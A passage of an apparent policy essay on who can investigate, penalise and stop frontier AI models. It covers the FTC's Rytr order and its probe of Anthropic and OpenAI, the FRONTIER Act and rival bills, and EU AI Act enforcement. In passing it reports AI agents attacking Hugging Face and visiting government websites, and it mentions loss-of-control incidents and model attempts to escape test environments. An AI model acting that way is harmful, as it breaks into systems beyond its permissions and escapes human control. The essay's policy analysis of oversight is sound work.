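The break-even chance of punishment is the gain divided by the maximum penalty, here one half. If early release were worth $90 million, even certain punishment wouldn't deter the breach, and the legislature would have to raise the maximum. If only one breach in five were punished, the maximum would have to exceed $2.5 million a day to outweigh a gain of $30 million.

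That one-in-five chance depends on several people. If the regulator investigates 80% of breaches and recommends a case in half of those, and the Justice Department sues in half of the cases it receives, the chance is 20%. With the same rule and maximum fine, an Attorney General who took every case would double the expected penalty to $24 million, and one who took a tenth of them would cut it to $2.4 million. In this example, the Attorney General has more effective authority over deterrence than the engineers who wrote the rule.

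An early stop order would cost the developer more than the expected penalty. If the $30 million arrives evenly over the 60 days and an official halts the model on day 10, the developer receives only $5 million. The lost $25 million is about twice the expected penalty for the full 60 days.

These figures leave out legal fees, lost customers and the harm done by antagonising officials. The phone companies told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", and frontier developers, some of which sell to the government, may be just as reluctant. But many cases settle for less than the maximum, and a two-month lead over a rival could be worth far more than $30 million.

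### The Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, not a frontier model, but its case shows that an enforcement decision can be reversed when the people voting on it change. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices because its service could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports the allegation that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that the tool was likely useful only for helping people post fake reviews.

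Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews. On 16 December 2024, the commission approved the order by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, both Republicans, dissented.

A year later Ferguson was chair, and he and Mark Meador were the only commissioners left (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). They set the order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites no new facts about the company. It finds that the original complaint described no violation, since it didn't allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. The commissioners concluded that without a violation, the order protected nobody and unduly burdened AI innovation.

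The White House had asked for this kind of result in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review all its orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the decision the agency's first action to carry out the plan. But Ferguson had made much the same legal argument in his 2024 dissent, where he warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The plan probably explains why the commission reopened the case when it did. Nobody voted against setting the order aside because of dismissals and departures at the commission.

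The legal argument is serious. The complaint cites thousands of generated reviews but no published fake, which leaves a gap in the evidence, and its theory could reach many general-purpose tools. Still, three commissioners had thought the evidence sufficient under the same statute. When an enforcement policy depends on such judgements, developers can't rely on it to outlast the majority that supports it.

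### The investigation of frontier developers

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation also covers METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Outside evaluators may become more careful about what they put in writing if their reports can draw them into an investigation.

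Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day. An investigation can influence a developer even if the agency never brings a case. Anthropic warned in its filing for the offering that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

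The FTC's stated concern is harm to consumers, because the statute it enforces bans unfair or deceptive practices and contains no rules on frontier models. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) mentions OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and others that visited government websites. These incidents don't fit the statute neatly, because neither Hugging Face nor the government was a consumer buying a product. The FTC's demand for marketing materials suggests an easier route, showing that a company misled customers about how safe its systems were.

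Ferguson's reasoning in Rytr could make a case harder. He and Meador rejected the unfairness claim partly because the complaint didn't show substantial injury to consumers, and defence lawyers would quote that. But unlike Rytr's hypothetical fake reviews, the break-ins happened. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right about the logs, developers will find it harder to blame the software.

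Accounts of the investigation mention no commission vote. The commission still had only two members, both Republicans, so no Democrat could have voted. National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026) reports that senators questioned the nominee, Christopher Mufarrige, also a Republican, on 1 December. He already runs the agency's consumer protection bureau, so as a third commissioner he could vote on cases his own staff had prepared.

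Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Curi. In October the force announced that all AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. It can't compel them to, but a developer that has just received 50 pages of questions from one of the force's leaders has good reason to comply. By 4 November the FTC had not announced a case against either company or a date for testimony, according to Infobae.

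### Remedies for inaction

Congress could copy the union elections law and require the regulator to investigate every serious incident report within, say, 30 days, and to sue if it finds probable cause. *Heckler* suggests that courts could enforce such a duty. But officials would spend time on weak cases and rush difficult ones to meet the deadline, and a reluctant head could still avoid "finding" probable cause. It seems better to require only that the regulator decide in writing, by the deadline, whether to act, with one extension allowed for stated reasons. The choice would remain with the regulator, but its head could not ignore a report. This would also avoid much of the constitutional argument over whether Congress can force the executive to prosecute.

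Public reporting would need even less from the courts. The regulator could publish how many incidents developers reported, how many it investigated and why it closed the rest. Developers would object that such reports expose trade secrets or help attackers, which is a good reason to delay some details but not the totals. A harder objection is that officials can ignore criticism, though this is less easy when Congress can use it. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. Their tracker includes a letter from 37 House Democrats urging the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate Google's treatment of schools that turn off AI for students. The day after the letter, Mufarrige told senators at his hearing that the FTC took Google's AI in schools very seriously, according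 to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

An inspector general, an auditor inside the government who reports to both the agency head and Congress, can read confidential files and find out whether a political head blocked a case that staff had recommended. But audits take months, and by then the model may be obsolete or its weights public. An inspector general also can't order anyone to sue, so the office is more useful for exposing a pattern of neglect than for reviving any one case. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

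An agency's refusal to act doesn't stop private parties with legal standing from bringing their own claims, as Dowd explains in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*. But private plaintiffs generally need an injury, so they tend to sue after the harm has occurred. Some would file weak cases in the hope of a settlement. American environmental laws offer a partial answer. They require citizens to give notice, often 60 days, before suing, and generally bar the suit if the government is already pursuing the violation in court. An AI law could do the same, though the whole breach in the testing example could happen within 60 days.

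State attorneys general are the strongest alternative, because they have public funding, investigative powers and voters of their own. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its document demands, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi reports that they allege the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Developers fear that 50 enforcers would make conflicting demands. Congress can reduce that risk by letting states enforce one federal standard, as the federal children's online privacy law already does. Under that law, a state that sues must notify the FTC, which may join the case, and the state can't sue a company over violations for which the FTC is already suing it.

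In the earlier example, a second enforcer with its own one-in-five chance of bringing a case would raise the chance of at least one case to 36%. If the developer pays only once, the expected penalty would rise to $21.6 million, still below the $30 million gain. The increase would be smaller if both enforcers relied on the same test results, because a federal regulator could weaken both cases by withholding those results from the states.

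## How do the bills before Congress divide the authority?

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and outside verifiers' findings, which would make it harder for a federal regulator to withhold evidence from them. The bill also assigns responsibility for almost every other decision about frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It has five original cosponsors, including his co-author Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance.

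### Who holds which power

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits most of the power between two Commerce Department officials. A new under secretary for AI security writes the rules, receives reports and licenses the independent verification organizations (IVOs). The secretary of commerce can order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. Federal and state attorneys general sue for penalties, and courts decide whether to impose them.

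A developer's duties depend on its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model. It must also tell the under secretary within 72 hours about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control. A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier.

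### Deadlines and thresholds

The under secretary has 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, which cover the minimum contents of a safety framework, the licensing of verifiers, and how big a change to a model or framework must be to trigger new duties. The secretary must first find an under secretary, and all three sets need public comment. White House review can take 90 days for a proposed rule and another 90 for the final one, so the reviews alone could use up the whole period.

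Some duties would start even if the under secretary missed the deadline for regulations. Large developers must publish a framework a year after enactment, and without regulations they would have more freedom to decide what is adequate. But the duty to hire a verifier would not start until a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and the bill sets no date for that licence. An under secretary who disliked outside verification could write the licensing rules on time, find every applicant inadequate and postpone the duty for years. A rejected applicant could sue, but probably nobody else could.

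The under secretary may raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. Yet the under secretary must also set each threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold. If developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same performance, in two years they could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with 2.5 × 10^25, and Commerce could not bring the new model under the law.

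The restriction prevents an agency from extending its authority to smaller companies without a vote in Congress. It also makes mistakes hard to correct. An under secretary who raised the computing threshold to 10^27 would exempt every model between the old threshold and the new one, and the text doesn't say whether a successor could lower it again. An increase can't take effect until 180 days after publication, which gives Congress some time to respond.

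### What the verifiers decide

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control.

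Experts could disagree widely about both sides of that comparison. The verifier makes the comparison first, using methods the under secretary approved when granting the licence, so in practice a private organisation would often decide whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

At least every six months, the verifier reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. But the bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that rejects the verifier's recommendations and says so honestly and on time. Its penalties for very large developers cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or filing a misleading report. Unless the under secretary found a way to require the fix through the framework regulations,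 the government would have to choose between accepting the refusal and issuing an emergency order.

Developers choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing their licence discourages this. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer ignored the recommendation. Licensed verifiers are immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so holding them accountable depends heavily on the under secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

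A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary doesn't have to issue an order in response. Only very large developers have verifiers, so the mandatory referrals cover a handful of companies. Other developers send their incident reports to the under secretary, and the bill doesn't specify when the under secretary must alert the secretary.

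### How an emergency order would work

The bill lets the secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement, and so could stop a model even if everyone in government who had tested it objected.

The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the secretary has already published methods for judging that kind of risk. Without published methods, the order would still need a written factual basis, but the department's engineers would not have to supply it.

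The bill's legal trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a risk of disaster. A secretary could argue that a model with weak safeguards presents such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but it couldn't rule on the question until the secretary issued a final order.

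| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| Day 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| Day 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| Day 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it on a new finding |

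Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order and disclose all the information behind it. But the secretary also makes the final determination and may choose the hearing officer. A final order can last indefinitely if the secretary makes a new finding every 90 days.

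Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June, and a provisional order of that length could begin and end without a judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it.

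Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill. It received no details of the threat before the June shutdown, according to its own side. A provisional order would have had to describe the danger, the preliminary reasons for acting, any possible fix and the conditions for lifting the order.

### The only federal route

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue over any order that bypasses it. The clause seems aimed at improvised measures like the ones the administration took in June, but whether it covers a measure depends on the reason the government gives for it.

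Lutnick's June letter relied on national security and the danger of foreign military use. A future secretary could cite the same grounds and argue that the clause doesn't apply. The developer would reply that the real fear was a catastrophic cyberattack, and a judge might agree, because the clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" for that reason. Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. The bill makes unauthorised actions unenforceable, but OpenAI complied with the White House's request even though it was never enforceable.

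The president could still tell the secretary to stop a model, but the clause would at least require a written order that Congress receives within three days.

### Penalties and the states

A developer that breaks the reporting or verification rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Defying an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The under secretary can't impose these penalties, so government lawyers have to seek them in court. This avoids the jury problem in *Jarkesy* but leaves the technical office dependent on those lawyers' priorities.

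State attorneys general who opt in can sue over the reporting and verification rules, but not over emergency orders. If the US Attorney General sues, states can't bring new cases over the same violations, and any they have already brought are paused, until the federal case ends. A US Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue and settle for a small penalty, but would have to publicly accuse the developer of a violation.

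States also depend on the under secretary because they opt in under regulations that the bill allows, but doesn't require, the under secretary to write. Without those regulations, a state might have to ask a court whether it could opt in.

In exchange for this enforcement role, states would lose much of their power to make rules. Section 9 would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers duties already in force. States could still pass laws to protect children and to regulate companies that use AI.

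Nothing in the bill makes the ban on state rules depend on the federal rules staying in force. If a court struck down the federal reporting duties on free speech grounds, for example, developers would argue that the ban still applied, and the public could end up with neither federal nor state reports.

### Does the bill create a working office?

Critics object that the July bill barely creates the office it relies on. The under secretary appears in one line of the definitions, under which the secretary appoints the official. No section sets up an office, authorises money for it or grants special power to hire technical experts. The under secretary can charge fees to large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

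The appointment is unusual because the Commerce Department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Skipping the Senate would save months, which matters because the first regulations are due in 180 days. The Constitution allows this if the secretary supervises the official closely enough. But nobody outside the department would examine the candidate, the bill sets no qualifications or term, and an under secretary who opposed an emergency order could be fired immediately.

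The lack of authorised funding is a weaker objection than it first appears, because an authorisation only permits spending and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. Congress could fund the office without an authorisation, or authorise a generous budget and never fund it. Still, if Congress doesn't set money aside for the office, the secretary decides how much of the department's existing budget it gets.

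Hiring is probably the most serious problem. The under secretary must judge whether a verifier's methods can detect dangerous capabilities, and the people who can do that also receive offers from frontier developers. CAISI employs some of these people, but the bill never mentions CAISI. The secretary would have to lend CAISI's testers to the new office or recruit a second group on ordinary federal pay.

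A small team could handle the routine reading. Suppose ten developers count as large and five of those as very large. The ten would send 40 quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and ten annual audits, and the verifiers would add at least ten reports. That makes at least 60 documents a year, or slightly more than one a week, not counting incident reports. But the same team would struggle to write three sets of regulations and set up a licensing system in its first six months.

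### What the June draft offered

Obernolte and Trahan had already written a version with more resources, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and released a discussion draft on 4 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. Penalties reached $1 million a day.

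The draft gave CAISI most of the duties that later went to the under secretary. It authorised $100 million a year for the centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. CAISI would have had more capacity than the July bill's office but no more independence, because the secretary would have appointed its director too.

The July bill added the emergency orders and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Employees could still report an incident confidentially, but the bill wouldn't stop a developer from firing them for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the secretary gained formal authority over release while the technical staff lost much of the money and hiring power that would have helped them judge a model.

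The two versions also differ on state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development in general, but the block would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The July bill would block fewer kinds of state law, with no expiry date.

### Trahan's revision

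The bill has changed again since July. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. The July text treats loss of control mainly as something to report afterwards. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, connects Subramanyam's proposal to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

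On 19 November, Trahan produced a new section-by-section summary. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that her version would let more protective state laws stand. According to the Politico account that Lau and colleagues summarise, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

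Letting stricter state laws stand would change who controls the minimum standard. Under the July text, an under secretary who wrote weak framework rules would set the limit for the whole country, because states couldn't go further on transparency or audits. If the federal rules were only a floor, California could respond to weak rules by passing stricter laws. Developers would then have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or use different procedures in different states, which Obernolte wanted to avoid.

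This change would not fix the July bill's other weaknesses. Congress could create by statute an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The rank is lower than under secretary, but the nominee would have a public hearing, and from January Democrats could reject anyone they thought unqualified or too close to the industry. The president could still dismiss the assistant secretary or temporarily rely on an acting one.

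A power to issue corrective orders would give the office an option between a verifier's advice and an emergency suspension. If a verifier found that a developer had stopped monitoring one of its models for misuse, the office could order the company to restore the monitoring within a week while the model stayed available. Such an order would be much less disruptive than a suspension, so officials would probably use it sooner and on weaker evidence. They might also use it to micromanage a developer's safety programme, so the statute should require a specific finding and allow a quick appeal.

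Congress could also let the office assign evaluators instead of leaving the choice to developers. Evaluators would have less reason to soften their findings if developers couldn't replace them. But whoever made the assignments could send the strictest evaluators to a company that had annoyed the White House. Random assignment from a list of qualified organisations would reduce that danger, if there were enough of them.

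### The other proposals

Several other proposals assign the same powers to different holders or haven't yet assigned them. In the table, "not named" means the sponsors mention a power in their announcement but don't say who would hold it. A dash means only that the accounts discussed here don't identify a holder.

| Proposal | Sets standards | Tests | Stops a model | Seeks penalties | Status in December 2026 |
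|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under secretary | Licensed verifier, hired by the developer | Secretary of commerce | Federal and state attorneys general | House bill; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named | Outside reviewer, not named | Not named | Not named | Outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | — | — | Homeland Security | — | Bill, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | — | Developer and registered evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | — | Private draft |
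| Cantwell's proposals | Federal agencies | Federal agencies and independent testers | — | — | Letter to the administration |
| House Science CAISI bill | — | CAISI | — | — | Cleared committee in June |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal government, with states free to go further | — | — | — | Advocacy position |

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises civil penalties, outside checks on developers' work and a targeted emergency power for "serious and immediate danger", and describes the federal rules as a floor for the states. Beyer is still taking advice on the text, so the sponsors can still decide who would hold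 the emergency power. The bill will differ sharply from the FRONTIER Act if they give that power to a court or require a technical official's agreement. If the secretary alone holds it, the main difference between the bills may be how they treat state law.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the final decision on suspending a model to judges, according to Politico's account, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay evaluators registered with Commerce, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, much the same test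 as in the FRONTIER Act.

Asking a judge first needn't take long, since courts can issue temporary orders within hours. It would also make the technical staff more important. Lutnick could act in June without showing a court any evidence, but under Anthropic's draft Commerce would need engineers who could convince a judge. But the judge would know little about the model, and a developer could bring far more experts than the government. If the evidence were uncertain, the model would probably stay available.

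Anthropic lost access to its own best models in June, so it has an interest in a slower and more demanding procedure. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the draft follows a framework the company published earlier in the year. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covered only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

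The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. The department might recognise an attack on power grids, hospitals or other essential services sooner than Commerce would, because it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect those services from hackers. But CAISI's testers work in Commerce, so Homeland Security would have to borrow them or build its own team.

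If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act without coordinating them, lawyers would argue over which applied. The FRONTIER Act says no other law authorises an emergency restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8 of the Act. A later Congress can override an earlier statute, but a developer would have good reason to ask a judge whether it had done so.

The House Science Committee's bill is the most modest of these proposals. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, and the committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the secretary would appoint the centre's director, through the under secretary who oversees the centre, within three months of enactment. The bill would make it harder for a future secretary to abolish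 the centre, but presumably not to dismiss its director.

In a nonbinding October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape a test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Three other senators, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than most of these proposals by requiring approval before release.

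Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has focused on the states. Its head, Brad Carson, told ArcaMax that the June draft turned the floor on state AI law into "a federal ceiling". More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also warned in a letter that month that the industry would use the provision to get their laws struck down in court. Their objection would still apply to the July bill, but much less to Trahan's revision or the SAFE AI Act.

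### What the new majorities and the veto change

All the bills before the current Congress expire when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can hold hearings on bills and choose which ones reach a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans.

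Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

President Trump hasn't had to decide on any of these bills, but his administration has opposed a milder state bill on frontier models. In February, the White House told a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill mainly required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Since then the administration has forced a frontier model offline, so it may now see more value in a clear legal power to do so.

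This president would gain more from the July FRONTIER Act than from Trahan's revision. The act would let a secretary he can dismiss stop a model, and it would displace three state laws that his administration dislikes. Democrats have little reason to accept those terms while Lutnick is secretary. They could offer a narrower block on state law in return for Senate confirmation and faster court review, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to Trahan's changes, and the bill would also need Republican votes in the Senate.

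A bill could also pass as part of a larger one the president wants to sign, because a president can't veto one section and sign the rest. In November, lawmakers tried to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The House Science Committee's CAISI bill would be the easiest to attach because it postpones the difficult choices about stopping models and displacing state law.

Committee politics may affect which department gets the power. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their jurisdictions. The committees that oversee Commerce have a reason to keep the regulator there, and those that oversee Homeland Security have a reason to prefer the Kill Switch Act. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects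 Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. If Congress passes a law before January 2029, Trump or his commerce secretary will probably choose the new office's first head.

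## Who decides in the European Union, Britain and China?

While Congress debates who should be able to stop a frontier model, the European Union has already given that power to the European Commission, its executive branch. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models since 2 August 2026. Britain's government tests frontier models but has no law designed to stop one. In China, a joint Communist Party and state body decides which models may be released to the public.

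### An office without powers of its own

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", in effect frontier models, must also assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National enforcement started slowly. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states.

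An amendment in force since 27 July gives the European Commission a larger share of supervision. Its AI Office now supervises both a model and the product built on it if the same company makes them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Developers deal mostly with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission rather than a separate regulator. The Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the rules on models and must entrust the work to the office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 88*). In practice it belongs to the department for digital policy, under Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Article 88 preserves the Commission's right to organise itself, so the Commission could split the office or replace its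 head without amending the Act.

The Commission's 27 members, one from each EU country, take decisions collectively, and 14 votes are enough to pass one. They settle much routine business in writing or let one commissioner decide for the rest. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. The Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole group by a two-thirds vote.

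Three bodies advise the office. The AI Board has a representative from each member state and, as Marcelin notes, only advises and coordinates. An advisory forum brings in companies, civil society groups and academics. The scientific panel consists of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission chose them and announced their two-year terms in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). With terms that short, the Commission could quietly drop a critic by not reappointing them in 2028.

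### From a warning to a fine

Suppose members of the panel discover that a model on sale in Europe can break into company networks without human help. The table shows how the case would move from their warning to a final judgment.

| Step | Who does the work | Who takes the legal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Panel members, who gather the evidence | The panel, by majority vote |
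| Information request (Article 91) | AI Office staff, who draft the questions and read the answers | The Commission |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office staff or outside experts, who test the model | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board; the Commission appoints experts and demands access |
| Measures (Article 93) | AI Office staff, who negotiate with the developer | The Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | AI Office staff, who prepare the findings | The Commission |
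| Review | Lawyers for the Commission and the developer | The EU's courts |

The panel needs at least a simple majority to issue an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part, according to its rules on EUR-Lex. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers, so it can also do nothing. It must tell the AI Board before it acts on an alert, so governments hear about a case early, including any that want to protect a national company. The Commission can also open a case without the panel. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a channel the Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and employees can use a whistleblower tool.

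The EU's scientific panel on AI can question a developer only through the European Commission. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to request the information it needs, and must justify the request.

If documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the concern is systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* names the office itself as the decision-maker only for this step, and the office still needs the Commission to demand access. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) let testers see source code and model weights and have the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In the US, testers at CAISI get only the access that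 developers agree to give them.

The Commission also picks the outside experts, whereas under the FRONTIER Act developers would choose their own verifiers. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto the choice.

### The power to withdraw a model

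Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The staff probably get much of their effective authority from this dialogue, because commissioners who see only a finished settlement have little basis for rewriting it.

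The conditions for these measures are oddly uneven. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can demand a recall, the most severe measure, if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". A court would still require the recall to be proportionate, a general principle of EU law, and would surely want evidence of danger. But the text lets the Commission decide how much danger justifies a recall.

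EU product rules that the Act applies to model providers normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before such a decision. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, Article 5 of the procedural rules lets the Commission act faster and keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5 sets no expiry date for the order, whereas the FRONTIER Act limits provisional orders to 45 days.

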